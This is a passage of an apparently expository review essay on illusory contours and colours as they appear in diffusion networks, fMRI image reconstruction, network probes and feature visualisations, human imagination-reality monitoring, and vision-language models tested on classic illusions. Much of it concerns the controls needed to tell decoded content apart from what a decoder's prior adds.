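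In Ranka and Chopra's main model, a diffusion network trained on photographs of churches, the difference was largest at the narrow middle of the network, where it averaged 0.66 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.26). Peak values ranged from 0.57 to 0.98 for six denoising models and from 0.21 to 0.49 for networks trained to classify pictures. Ranka and Chopra conclude that training to remove noise matters more than the network's architecture.

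That conclusion needs some caution. The search covered 246 combinations of layer and noise level in the main model, and a wider search tends to find higher peaks. Training was also not always necessary for a high score. One of five untrained copies of a diffusion transformer reached 0.74, above the trained version's 0.71, although the median for the untrained copies was only 0.36.

The word "illusion" is also questionable, because a difference in activation between regions could be a correct response to their different backgrounds. Units in the middle of these networks have large receptive fields, so they respond to a region's surroundings as well as to the region itself. The boxes that mark the regions also contain some of the background, as the researchers acknowledge. When they rotated the rest of the picture by 180 degrees and left the boxes in place, the difference hardly changed, so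 it did not depend on the more distant surroundings.

As a control, the researchers removed the illusory surroundings and found a smaller difference between the regions. This supports their interpretation, but the confidence interval for the comparison barely included zero. They also compared activations with the predictions of a model of human brightness perception. The correlation reached 0.78 in one layer for a classic brightness illusion, but averaged about zero across the 35 colour pictures. Ranka and Chopra attribute the low average to the brightness model, which does not handle colour.

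A stronger test would be to train a decoder on the network's activations for patches that really are lighter or darker, then apply it to the identical patches in an illusion. If the decoder's output differed between those patches in the direction people see, the network would represent illusory lightness much as it represents real lightness. Shin and colleagues used this approach for illusory bars in mice.

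Ranka and Chopra showed that the signal affects later processing. In the layer just before the peak, they set to zero the 140 channels that responded most differently to the two regions. (A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter at different positions.) This reduced the difference at the peak by 44%, compared with 5% for random sets of 140 channels. The median reduction fell to 22% on pictures that had not been used to select the channels.

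Ranka and Chopra then tested whether the signal reached the restored picture. They ran the denoiser on a version of the image without the illusory surroundings and replaced its activations in the middle of the network with those from the illusion. On a scale where 0 means no change in the pixels and 1 means complete transfer, the effect was about 0.004, which was not significantly different from zero. Three other diffusion models gave similar results. They call these signals "perceptual phantoms".

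The scale is hard to interpret, because an illusion built from identical greys has no difference in pixel values to transfer. The lack of an effect on the output is unsurprising, since a denoiser learns to reproduce the clean picture, in which the two regions are the same. A network could respond to the surroundings in its middle layers and still correctly restore equal greys. But the result matters for interpreting activations. Someone who looked only at the middle layers could report a difference between the two regions that is absent from both the input and the output.

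Diffusion models may also show illusions partway through a run. Ranka and Chopra cite a 2025 study by Gomez-Villa and colleagues, who found that the partly noisy images at this stage contain brightness and colour shifts like those people see in illusions. The shifts were in decoded pixels, not in a layer's activations. Ranka and Chopra suspect that they arise because noise destroys a patch's surroundings faster than the patch itself.

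### Prediction errors and human judgements

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* tested 25 image and video generators by adding noise to a picture and measuring each model's error in predicting its training target, such as the noise. A larger error suggests that the picture fits the model's prior less well. The paper did not measure restored pictures or activations.

One test used the Thatcher illusion. Turning the eyes and mouth of a face upside down makes it look grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole picture is upside down. The study used 140 faces, each shown upright and upside down. For every altered picture, it compared the increase in the model's error with the drop in human observers' naturalness ratings. Another test used 288 pairs of computer-generated scenes with swapped shadows, swapped reflections or inconsistent lighting.

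The five models that agreed best with people reacted to the altered faces much as people did. Their errors rose by a median of 2.44 standard deviations for upright faces and 0.91 for inverted ones, while human ratings fell by 2.73 and 1.09. The correlation between a model's errors and human ratings had a median of 0.75 (maximum 0.84) across individual faces and 0.33 (maximum 0.64) for the scenes. The models reacted too weakly to reflections of the wrong colour, which people found very unnatural.

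The study needed to compare paired pictures because the error for a single picture depended heavily on how complex the picture was. Median correlations between single-picture error and human ratings ranged from −0.20 to 0.24. The paired result suggests that the models have learned how the parts of a face or scene go together. The effect also extended beyond the altered pixels, since changing a shadow on the floor could raise the error on the object above it.

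The models' agreement with people usually peaked at higher noise levels than their overall sensitivity to the changes did, in 20 of the 25 models for faces and all 25 for scenes. The study suggests that a diffusion model forms the general layout of a picture while it is still fairly noisy and the fine detail later. If so, human-like expectations may influence a restoration most in its middle rounds.

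However, a larger prediction error does not show that a model would change the picture to suit its prior. Researchers calculate this error by comparing the model's prediction with the correct answer, and the resulting number contains no illusory feature. A more direct test would be to add heavy noise to an upright Thatcher face, have the models restore it, and check whether the restored eyes and mouth are the right way up.

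## Decoders that add content of their own

Brain decoding has much the same problem as image restoration, because some of what the decoded picture shows may come from the decoding program. The program works from measurements of brain activity, usually fMRI, and the original may be something nobody else can inspect, such as a mental image. A feature in the decoded picture is evidence about the brain only if it came from the measured activity.

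### From a brain scan to a picture

The first decoders chose among a few categories. Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*, trace the field from there to today's detailed reconstructions. Most current systems work in two steps:

1. A regression converts the signals from a person's voxels into features, which are the activations an artificial network would have for the picture the person is viewing. Researchers fit the regression on brain responses to pictures they know.
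2. An image generator turns the predicted features into a picture. It has already learned from a large collection of images, and researchers usually leave it unchanged.

Either step can add content that the brain activity does not contain. The regression may predict features that usually accompany the ones the activity does contain, as could have happened with Abdelhack and Kamitani's blurred aeroplanes. The generator has to give every pixel a value, and where the features don't determine that value, it relies on its prior, as a restoration network does.

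The generator gets most of the suspicion, but the regression can invent things too. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, show why. In the usual kind of linear regression, every prediction is a weighted sum of the features of the training pictures:

predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + ... + mₙyₙ

Here y₁ holds the features of the first training picture, and the weights m₁ to mₙ depend on the new brain activity. Suppose there are three features: fur, wings and wheels. The training pictures show giraffes, (1, 0, 0), and aeroplanes, (0, 1, 1). Any weighted sum of these has equal values for wings and wheels. When the person looks at a bird, (0, 1, 0), the closest the regression can get is (0, 0.5, 0.5), and a generator given those features will probably draw an aeroplane. The wheels come from the training set and would appear even if the brain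 activity clearly showed there were none.

Adding cars, (0, 0, 1), to the training set solves the problem. An aeroplane minus a car is (0, 1, 0), so the regression can now predict a bird without having been trained on one. Shirakawa and colleagues call the earlier failure "output dimension collapse". In their simulations, a regression trained on a few clusters of features never identified a new cluster, however much data it had. With enough training clusters, it identified new clusters as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so the training pictures don't have to include every possible combination of features.

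Real training sets contain thousands of different pictures, so wings and wheels would not be perfectly correlated. But this kind of regression favours the directions in which the training features vary most, as Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Seeing Without Seeing*. If the pictures fall into clusters, the predictions tend to stay near those clusters. Predicting each feature from its own small set of voxels may help, and *Phantom Evidence* (2026) credits Otsuka and colleagues with analysing a remedy of this kind mathematically.

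### Realistic pictures from familiar categories

Shirakawa and colleagues tested two well-known reconstruction methods, Takagi and Nishimoto's and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser. Both use brain activity to predict features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and then use those features to guide a diffusion model. Their developers had evaluated both on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 fMRI samples per person.

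The dataset is less varied than its size suggests. The researchers mapped the CLIP features of the captions and found about 40 clusters, each described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test pictures came from the same clusters as the training pictures, and many had a close match in the training set, with the same kind of object in a similar layout.

On this dataset, Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and meaning of the test pictures. The researchers then tried both methods on Deeprecon, whose test pictures come from different categories than its training pictures. The reconstructions still looked realistic but were much less accurate. Even when people had viewed simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that differed greatly from the shapes. An older method, iCNN, adjusts an image until its features in a recognition network match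 those decoded from the brain. It gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets.

The comparison with iCNN needs some caution, because Kamitani's laboratory both developed iCNN and collected Deeprecon. Deeprecon also has only 1,200 training pictures, compared with 8,859 for one person in the other dataset, so the newer methods may have failed partly for lack of data.

A second test, within the Natural Scenes Dataset, avoids the difference in size. The researchers removed one cluster, such as skiing, from the training set and asked whether the regression could still assign test pictures from that cluster to the correct one of the 40 clusters. A control regression was trained on the same number of pictures, with no cluster excluded. Accuracy fell sharply for every cluster when it was removed from training, and it was often 0%, although guessing would give 2.5%. A result below chance makes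 sense if the regression assigns pictures from the missing cluster, such as those of skiers, to clusters that remain in the training set.

The score that most studies report hardly registers this failure. In pairwise identification, a prediction counts as correct if it is more similar to the true picture than to one other test picture. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and a decoder recovers the category but nothing else. It will be at chance when both pictures come from the same category. If q is its accuracy when they come from different ones, then

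accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

With perfect discrimination between categories (q = 1), accuracy is 75% for two categories, 95% for ten and 98.75% for 40, even though the decoder has recovered nothing that distinguishes one giraffe from another.

Showing only the best of several outputs can make a decoder look accurate even on random data. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test picture and showed the one most similar to the original. Ozcelik and VanRullen did not do this. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated the procedure after shuffling each voxel's values across the test pictures, which destroyed the link between brain activity and picture, and still obtained convincing examples. With so few kinds of output, one of five attempts will sometimes resemble the target by chance.

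They also tested the generator separately by giving it a picture's true features, which a perfect regression would have predicted. Both CLIP-based methods then produced pictures that had the right meaning but looked different from the original, while iCNN's output closely resembled it. Better brain data would therefore not have made the details in the CLIP-based pictures reliable.

Shirakawa and colleagues describe the realistic reconstructions as a blend of classification and hallucination. If a person looks at a giraffe and the decoder draws a giraffe, the category probably came from the brain, but the pose, the markings and the trees behind it may not have. A reader can't tell from the picture which features came from the brain.

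### Pictures of what people imagine

Mental images are a more interesting target than photographs for studies of feedback, because the picture is absent from the input. In 2019, Shen and colleagues recorded fMRI from three people as they imagined 10 natural and 15 artificial images they had memorised. Their method, iCNN, gave recognisable results for imagined shapes but poor ones for imagined natural images.

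In 2024, Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima reanalysed the same recordings in *Mental Image Reconstruction from Human Brain Activity* and reported success with both seen and imagined images. They had added CLIP features and what they described as Bayesian sampling, which adds random noise to the image's code as the program improves it. According to the project's *FAQ (English)*, pairwise identification of imagined natural images was 75.3% correct with their method and 50.3%, almost exactly chance, with Shen and colleagues' method.

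Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, dispute this. They used the code Koide-Majima and colleagues released and found worse reconstructions for pictures the original paper had not shown. The pictures in the main figures came from one of the three participants. The program also gives different results each time it runs, and repeated runs did not consistently match the quality of the published examples.

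Their strongest objection concerns the 75%, which Koide-Majima and colleagues obtained by scoring each reconstruction in the same feature space the program had used to make it. The program searches for a picture whose features match those decoded from the brain. If the search succeeds, comparing either set of features with the target's gives the same result, whatever the picture looks like. The score therefore measures the regression and is weak evidence about the picture.

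The reanalysis generated pictures from the decoded CLIP features alone. The pictures looked substantially different from the targets. Identification was still about 75% correct in CLIP's feature space, but it fell to near chance when the researchers compared pixels instead.

However, a reconstruction can resemble its target and still score poorly on pixel comparison. When Shen and colleagues reconstructed imagined shapes, people matched the reconstructions to their targets correctly 83.2% of the time, compared with 51.9% for pixel correlation. The CLIP result also shows that the brain activity contained some information about what people imagined, though not that the reconstructed pictures looked like it.

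The reanalysis removed the two additions, separately and together. None of the four versions was consistently closest to the targets by measures that the program had not used. The sampling step changed each pixel by an average of only about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, so it was unlikely to help. The laboratory behind the older method did this reanalysis and has a stake in the outcome, but others can easily repeat most of its checks.

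The *FAQ (English)* does not mention the reanalysis, though it defends some of the same choices. It says the comparison was fair because each method was scored with its own similarity measure. I find this unconvincing, because it means 75.3% and 50.3% come from two different tests. It also says the team had prepared for human ratings but left them out because results depend on who does the rating, and no reviewer had asked for them. Averaging over many people would remove much of the variation between raters, and raters have the advantage of judging what the picture looks like.

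More recent evidence for imagery decoding is better controlled. Zhang, Liang and Zhou compile results from two reports in which 500 people judged reconstructions. In each pair they were shown, the wrong option was a picture that the same program had made from different brain activity, so the generator's prior could not favour the right one. For the MIRAGE method, raters chose correctly 84% of the time when participants had seen the picture and 78% when they had imagined it. For MindEye2, the figures were 83% and 57%. Imagined content evidently reaches the reconstructions, although a method that works well for seen pictures may not work as well for imagined ones.

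These scores are still limited in a way that scores for seen pictures are not, because the experimenter knows which picture participants were supposed to imagine but not what they actually imagined. Someone asked to recall a photograph of a dog may imagine the dog facing the other way. A decoder that reconstructed this correctly would score lower than one that produced the memorised photograph from its prior. The review found that every imagery reconstruction scored against an image used a picture that participants had learned before the session, and that none had tested a scene that a person made up.

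Zhang, Liang and Zhou propose measuring how much of a score depends on the brain activity. A researcher runs the program as usual, runs it again with activity from another trial, and subtracts the second score from the first. In an invented example, identification is 80% correct with the right activity, 50% with activity from a different category, and 78% with activity from another picture in the same category. Of the 30 points above chance, 28 reflect the category and only 2 depend on the particular picture. Zhang, Liang and Zhou acknowledge that the measure still needs validating on independent data, and a difference within a category would not show that every visible detail came from the brain activity.

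The recorded activity can also contain information other than what the decoder is meant to read. In the largest public EEG dataset on imagery, the target picture appears for four seconds before each period of imagining, so a decoder might pick up leftover activity from seeing the picture. Other experiments show all the pictures of one category in a single block, so slow drift in the recording can reveal the block and therefore the category. One reanalysis found that accuracy fell to chance when the design avoided such blocks.

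### Reconstructing an illusory line

Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity*, provide a much better example of decoded content that the image lacks. They trained decoders on seven people's brain responses to 3,200 natural images. The participants then viewed abutting gratings, where people see an illusory line where two sets of lines meet, and neon colour spreading, in which red seemed to fill a blank region.

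The decoders used activity from a single eight-second trial to predict the activations of a feedforward recognition network similar to AlexNet, and a generator turned those activations into a picture. The researchers then checked whether the most prominent line orientation in each picture was closer to the illusory line or to the real lines. In the 275 trials where the illusory and real lines were 90 degrees apart, the most prominent orientation was closer to the illusory line 61.1% of the time.

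In the main control, the researchers gave the generator the network's own activations for the illusory figure, without using brain activity. If the network or the generator tended to complete such figures, the illusory line should have appeared in these pictures too. It almost never did, even when the researchers added noise to the activations, and the difference from the brain-based pictures was significant in all seven people. Individual units in the network also showed no shared tuning for real and illusory lines.

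Two other generators produced similar lines and colours. One of them, a diffusion model, also added components that looked like flowers and other natural objects, which clearly came from its prior. The illusory lines and colours are more credible than the flowers because they appeared with all three generators.

The reconstructions also changed with the strength of the illusion. The illusory orientation was about equally common with 19 lines and with 9, but less common with 3, which produce a weaker illusion. The control for one of the colour figures kept the red lines but thinned the adjoining black ones, which weakens or abolishes the spreading colour that people see. The red was largely missing from reconstructions of this control. Within the line figures, the illusory orientation was strongest where people see the illusory line, particularly in reconstructions from V1, V2 and V3.

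These controls make it very unlikely that the generator drew the illusion by itself, but they test the regression less thoroughly. In natural images, a row of line ends often marks the edge of something in front of the lines, so the regression could have learned to predict an edge from voxels that respond only to line ends. Cheng and colleagues' main control can't detect this, because it bypasses the regression. Removing lines also removes line ends, so the weaker result with three lines doesn't show whether the regression added the edge. The added noise was independent for each unit, but a regression's errors may be correlated across units in ways that form a line.

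One way to separate the explanations would be to predict each voxel's response to the illusory figures with a purely feedforward model of early vision, then run those predictions through the same decoders. If an illusory line appeared, the regression would have added it. Another way would be to show a figure in which the same person sometimes sees the illusion and sometimes doesn't, and decode the two kinds of trial separately.

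The colour results were less uniform. With a figure made of short coloured lines, the colour reconstructed from activity across the whole visual cortex was stronger than in the control for all seven people. With a figure made of four discs, it was stronger for three of six people, and for only two when the reconstruction used activity from V1. Bergmann and colleagues could decode illusory colour from V1's superficial layers with a fairly similar figure, but their decoder only had to distinguish red from green, while Cheng and colleagues' had to reconstruct red in the right place.

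The experiment is good evidence that illusory lines are present in human visual activity, but it doesn't show whether feedback or lateral connections produced them. Cheng and colleagues also accept that their method cannot establish that the activity causes the experience.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers who study artificial networks use similar decoders, called probes. They record a layer's activations for many inputs and train a classifier to read some property from those activations. Measurement noise and missing units are not a problem here, but the probe may compute the property itself.

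Suppose someone trains a probe to detect whether four notched discs form a Kanizsa square. The directions of the notches provide all the information it needs, so a sufficiently flexible probe could learn the task from the raw pixels, which contain no illusory contour. The same probe would succeed on any layer that preserves the notches. Its success would show that the layer contains enough information to detect the square, but not that the layer has already detected it.

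John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in 2019, in work on language models. Besides the real task, such as labelling parts of speech, they trained each probe on a control task in which every word had a label chosen at random. The network can't have represented those labels, so a probe that does well must have memorised them. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

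In an invented example, a large probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. A small probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, so its result is better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes had low selectivity on the language model they studied. One layer gave slightly higher accuracy for parts of speech, but another gave much higher selectivity, so the choice of measure also affected which layer seemed to matter.

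For illusory figures, a researcher could give each arrangement of discs a random label and keep it fixed while the position and size of the figure vary. This would reveal a probe that memorises arrangements. It might miss a probe that learns a simple rule, such as "all notches face inwards", because such a rule is easier to learn than a list of random labels. Running the same probe on the pixels and on an untrained copy of the network would detect this. The untrained copy matters because one of Ranka and Chopra's untrained copies had a larger illusion signal than the trained model.

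A stricter approach is to train the probe only on real edges and then test it on illusory ones, as Shin and colleagues did in mice. The probe then cannot learn to infer edges from notches. Cheng and colleagues' use of natural images follows the same logic.

### Pictures made from a network's activations

Feature visualisation, another way to study a network, works like DeepDream but usually targets a single unit. It synthesises a picture that is supposed to show what that unit responds to. Without further constraints, the picture is often full of fine, noise-like patterns, so researchers add an image prior, which may favour smooth pictures or restrict the search to pictures that a generator can produce. The unit determines only how strongly it responds to each candidate picture, so two priors can give very different pictures for the same unit.

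Feature visualisations may also reveal little about how a network processes ordinary images. In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose feature visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks behaved on natural images. They also found that unaltered networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images. A visualisation of a contour would therefore be weak evidence that the unit signals contours in the gap of a Kanizsa figure. It shows what can excite the unit, but the experimenter would still have to present the figure to the network and measure the unit's response.

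Inversion starts instead from the activations for a particular image and looks for a picture that reproduces them. Shirakawa and colleagues did this with VGG19, a recognition network with 19 layers, using three kinds of search:

| Constraint on the picture | Deepest layer that gave a reasonable recovery |
|---|---|
| Direct search over pixels | About the 11th |
| Weak prior, with no knowledge of natural images | 13th |
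| Generator trained on natural images | 15th |

Shirakawa and colleagues take this as evidence that late layers keep much of the detail in the image. That seems right for the 11th layer, where the search worked with little help. For the 15th, the prior must have contributed something, because the same activations did not give a reasonable picture without it. It may have helped the search find information that was in the activations, or it may have filled in details that natural images usually have.

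Unusual images can help show whether a recovered feature came from the activations or the prior. If inverting the activations for a three-eyed face recovers the third eye, that eye must have been in the activations, because the prior would have made it less likely. If the result is an ordinary face, the prior has probably filled in what the activations left open. The illusory shapes that Kobayashi and Nishida recovered from early layers could be tested similarly, using several different priors, including one that favours blank gaps. An illusory contour that remained under all of them would be much harder to attribute to the search.

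### What each control excludes

No single control covers both the regression and the generator. The ones below apply to brains and artificial networks alike, with small changes.

| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled or random activations, with the same number of attempts and the same selection | Success that needs no information from the activations | The activations may supply only the category |
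| Activations from another picture in the same category | Success from the category alone | Individual details may still come from the prior |
| Categories held out of training | A decoder that only sorts inputs into familiar categories | Details added within a correctly decoded new category |
| A decoder trained only on stimuli without the illusory feature | A decoder that has learned to link this illusion's cues to its answer | Links that it learned from other images, such as line ends and edges |
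| The generator run without the activations, using the stimulus's own features | A generator or feature network that completes the figure by itself | A regression that adds the feature |
| The generator given the true features of a known picture | A generator that can't reproduce the original even from perfect input | Errors in decoding those features |
| A score that the program did not optimise | Agreement that the program has built into its own output | Whether the score matches what people see |
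| A probe trained on random labels, on pixels or on an untrained network | A probe that memorises or computes the answer itself | Whether the network uses the information |

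## When an activation counts as something perceived

Even if a decoder passes all these controls, and the feature is in the activations but not in the image, researchers still have to decide whether the brain or network perceives it. Adesnik left this open for his stimulated mice, while Pang and colleagues wrote that their network "sees" the square.

### What matching content can show

One view is that early visual activity is the percept, or its closest correlate, whenever it matches the activity that a real stimulus produces. The best argument for this view is that the activity corresponds closely to what people see. Cheng and colleagues reconstructed fewer illusory lines from brain activity when the figure produced a weaker illusion, and a decoder trained on V1 responses to illusory colours could classify real ones. The view also fits the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the lines still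 look unequal after a person measures them, perhaps because measuring doesn't change the activity in their visual cortex.

The hidden quarter of a scene is a problem for this view, because V1 carries information about it and people don't see it. A defender can reasonably reply that the match was poor, because V1 held a rough outline of the hidden region, far less than visible trees or buildings would produce. But the defender then has to specify how good a match must be, and in what respects.

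A sceptic would say that even a perfect match in content doesn't show that something is perceived, because expectation, imagery and memory may use the same activity. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why a brain might work this way. Someone who imagines turning a couch to get it through a door needs to know how couches look from different angles, which the visual system has already learned. A separate system for imagination would need a copy of everything the visual system knows, including the learned connections that predict what happens next. Copying only the current picture wouldn't help, just as you can't play a video game using a photograph of it. Reusing the visual system avoids this duplication, but the brain then needs another way to tell which activity is about the real world.

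Recordings from single neurons support the idea that recall reuses neurons involved in perception. Nautilus' *The Biological Basis of Imagination* describes a study of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients looked at faces and objects and later recalled them, and some of the same neurons were active both times. If a decoder outputs "face" from the activity of such neurons, that content alone doesn't show whether the patient is seeing a face or remembering one.

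Those neurons are in a fairly late part of the visual system, though. According to the review *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* (2024), it is still debated whether early visual cortex takes part in imagery at all. Where early activity does occur, it may differ in other ways. For example, Bergmann and colleagues found activity for imagined and illusory colours at different depths of V1. So the sceptic is right about a decoder that reads only content, but one that also reads the strength, depth and timing of the activity might do better.

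On a third view, a system perceives a feature, such as an edge, if its later stages treat it as part of the scene, for example by reporting it or reaching for it. A V1 signal that made a mouse report a bar would count, but the signals that Ranka and Chopra found in the middle of a denoiser would not, because they had no measurable effect on the restored picture. This approach is attractive because researchers can test it in an artificial network without first settling whether the network has experiences.

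But later stages can produce conflicting results. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines will cut two equal pieces of string to cover them but still say that one line looks longer. If what a person perceives depends on how later stages use an activation, we need to specify which use counts. The natural choice is the judgement of how things look, but a trained animal or network might report that judgement because of what it expects.

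### How people tell imagery from sight

In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly showed faint pictures of the same objects there. Nobody noticed the pictures, and people apparently took them for their own imagery. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* describes a later study by Segal and Fusella, who found that imagining something made people less sensitive to real stimuli, especially in the same sense. Other attempts to replicate Perky's result failed. One reason, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023), is that some tested people repeatedly, and people change their answers once they know what the experiment is about.

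Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by giving each person only one critical trial. Online participants imagined a tilted grating while watching flickering noise, then rated how vivid their imagery was. On the last trial, a real grating slowly emerged from the noise until it was just about detectable. Its tilt either matched the imagined one or was at right angles to it. Participants rated their imagery again and then said whether a real grating had been there.

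The researchers compared three models. If the brain keeps imagery and sight apart, the imagined tilt should make no difference. If it attributes anything that matches an intended image to imagination, as Perky's result suggests, people should say "real" less often when the tilts match. The third model adds the two signals together:

say "real" if (signal from imagery + signal from the eyes) > threshold

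Suppose the threshold is 2, the signal from the eyes is 1.2 and the signal from imagery is 1. If the real and imagined gratings have the same tilt, the signals add up to 2.2 and the person says "real". If the tilts differ, the signal for the real grating is only 1.2 and the person says "imagined". The model uses the same total for vividness, so people who say "real" should also report more vivid imagery.

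The results from about 270 people fit the third model. When the tilts matched, 41% said the grating was real, compared with 25% when they didn't. Among people with matching tilts, those who said "real" rated the vividness of their imagery 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for those who said "imagined".

These results alone don't show that people mistake imagery for sight. A real grating was present in both conditions, so everyone who said "real" was correct, and imagining a tilt may have helped them spot it. In a second experiment with 339 people, no grating ever appeared. Those who wrongly said "real" had again reported more vivid imagery than the others (2.8 against 2.29), and better detection can't explain that. But each person contributed only one critical trial, so the comparison is between different people. Someone who tends to give high vividness ratings may also be more willing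 to say "real".

Repeated trials can deal with that problem, but they require telling people that real gratings may appear. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022), in *Imagery adds stimulus-specific sensory evidence to perceptual detection*, asked people to detect gratings while imagining them, and concluded that imagery adds evidence for the specific pattern imagined. Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, used a similar task in a scanner, with diagonal stripes present on exactly half the trials. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, people were more likely to report stripes when they were imagining the same pattern, even if the screen showed only noise.

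In the scans, activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region well beyond V1, reflected the combined strength of imagery and sight, and its fluctuations from trial to trial predicted when people would confuse the two. A frontal network encoded the yes-or-no judgement, and the researchers think the anterior insula compares the fusiform signal with a threshold.

This is better evidence than the online experiments for a judgement of reality made outside early visual cortex, but it is still correlational. Attention to the stripes could raise both fusiform activity and the chance of saying "real". Dijkstra told Scientific American that the team would have to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to show cause and effect, which is technically very difficult.

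In the earlier paper's reanalysis of scans from 35 people, imagery vividness and the visibility of seen pictures both correlated with activity in the anterior insula and two frontal regions. A decoder generalised between vividness and visibility in these regions with only 52% to 53% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that these regions might track attention, and the reanalysis doesn't rule out that explanation.

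Using signal strength to distinguish perception from imagination is also an old and long-disputed idea. David Hume held that vivid appearances seem real and faint ones imaginary, which his contemporary Thomas Reid thought was nonsense. *Imagery*, a review of how imagery interferes with perception, argues that vividness cannot be the only criterion, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects. They can also move an image around at will, which they can't do with a real object. Dijkstra accepts that plausibility probably matters too, since someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly will probably still not think it is real.

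Control doesn't reliably distinguish imagined from perceived content either. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea note that images sometimes come to mind unbidden, and that people also use top-down control when they pay attention to something real. This makes it hard to identify imagined content by showing that feedback produced it, since feedback can also take part in seeing a real object.

Some theorists think that the brain has a dedicated signal for reality, separate from vividness. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues looked for this signal in two public sets of brain scans (*How does your brain know what's real?*, conference abstract, 2026). They searched for regions where activity differed between seeing and imagining regardless of the object, and found candidates in the frontal and parietal cortex and in the left ventral occipital cortex. But imagining takes a different kind of effort from looking,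 which could explain the difference without a reality signal. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to keep the task the same while people's judgements of what is real changed.

The title of Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming's *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (2024) suggests that people may have little insight into these errors. Asking participants how sure they are is therefore a poor way to check whether they saw or imagined a feature they reported.

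The same early activity in V1 could lead to different judgements, depending on what else feeds the later signal and where the threshold lies. This favours the approach that looks at how an activation is used, but not decisively, because the experiments measured judgements, and a person might see something faint and misjudge its source.

### Whether beliefs change what people see

Researchers also disagree about how high up top-down influence can start. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a person's beliefs and goals can't change the processing in early vision. On his account, they can direct attention beforehand and affect how the person interprets the result. The usual example is again the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

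Pylyshyn's view is about whether beliefs alter perception, so it is compatible with feedback within the visual system. A higher visual area could complete a Kanizsa square and send the missing edges back to V1 using rules that the visual system has learned, whatever the viewer thinks about the drawing. Evidence for feedback therefore doesn't show that beliefs alter perception, although writers on both sides sometimes conflate the two.

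Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl revived the argument in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016). They argued that experiments claiming to show that cognition affects perception usually measured something else, such as judgement, memory, attention or a wish to please the experimenter. In one test, they re-examined a report that people rate a room as darker after recalling something unethical they have done, but replaced the rating scale with patches of grey. If guilt makes everything look darker, the patches should look darker too and the effect should cancel out. It didn't, which suggests that the recollection had changed people's answers and not how the room looked to them.

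The same logic would be useful for illusory features. If an instruction makes people report a red tint in a blank region, researchers could ask them to match the tint using a patch that the instruction should also tint. A real change in appearance should affect both the region and the patch, so it should cancel out in the match.

The best reply to Firestone and Scholl concerns attention. If a belief leads someone to attend to one tilt, and V1 neurons that prefer that tilt respond more strongly as a result, the belief has changed early visual activity. Firestone and Scholl compare many such cases to moving one's eyes, which changes what a person sees without showing that thought has entered visual processing. The comparison works well for attention to a place. It is less convincing for attention to a feature, because the image on the retina stays the same and the change occurs inside the visual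 system. The two sides agree on much of what happens in these cases but disagree about what to call it.

Mooney images are another difficult case because seeing the original photograph changes how the patches look, apparently for good. A defender of closed early vision can attribute this to visual memory, since hearing a description is not the same as seeing the photograph. The imagery experiments are harder to classify. Participants chose what to imagine, and this affected what they took to be real, but imagining a grating is not the same as believing that one is there. In Haarsma and colleagues' experiment, a tone created an expectation, but the expectation barely changed what people reported.

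### When a model's answer departs from its visual activations

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, separate seeing from judging more sharply than a brain does. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (Chen, Tan and Shen, 2026) describes a common design in which an image encoder first turns the picture into a list of vectors. The language layers then process a sequence containing these vectors, the user's prompt and the answer so far. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

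In this design, the encoder receives no feedback, so its activations are the same whether the user asks about a dog or a bicycle. If the picture comes before the question, the activations at the image positions in the language layers don't depend on the question either, because those positions can't attend to later tokens. The model can therefore give a false answer even when its visual activations represent the picture correctly.

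The design does contain a different loop, which runs through the text and doesn't reach the encoder. Each word of the answer becomes input for the next, so a model that has written "The man is walking his" may write "dog" regardless of what the picture shows.

Some systems use text during visual processing. Some earlier models processed text and image regions together in a shared network, and MDETR, which locates objects, uses the text query during detection. A prompt placed before the picture can also affect the image positions in the language layers. Developers of large commercial models often don't publish enough detail for outsiders to check which design they use.

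Optical illusions show how far a model's answers can depend on memory. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 classic illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for instance, two equal discs look unequal because larger circles surround one and smaller circles the other. A model that answers "equal" is correct, but it may only have recognised a famous figure. The researchers therefore also altered features such as size, in ten graded steps, so that the correct answer changed. As a control, they removed the surrounding elements that cause the illusion. Models had to answer both "same?" and "different?" correctly to score.

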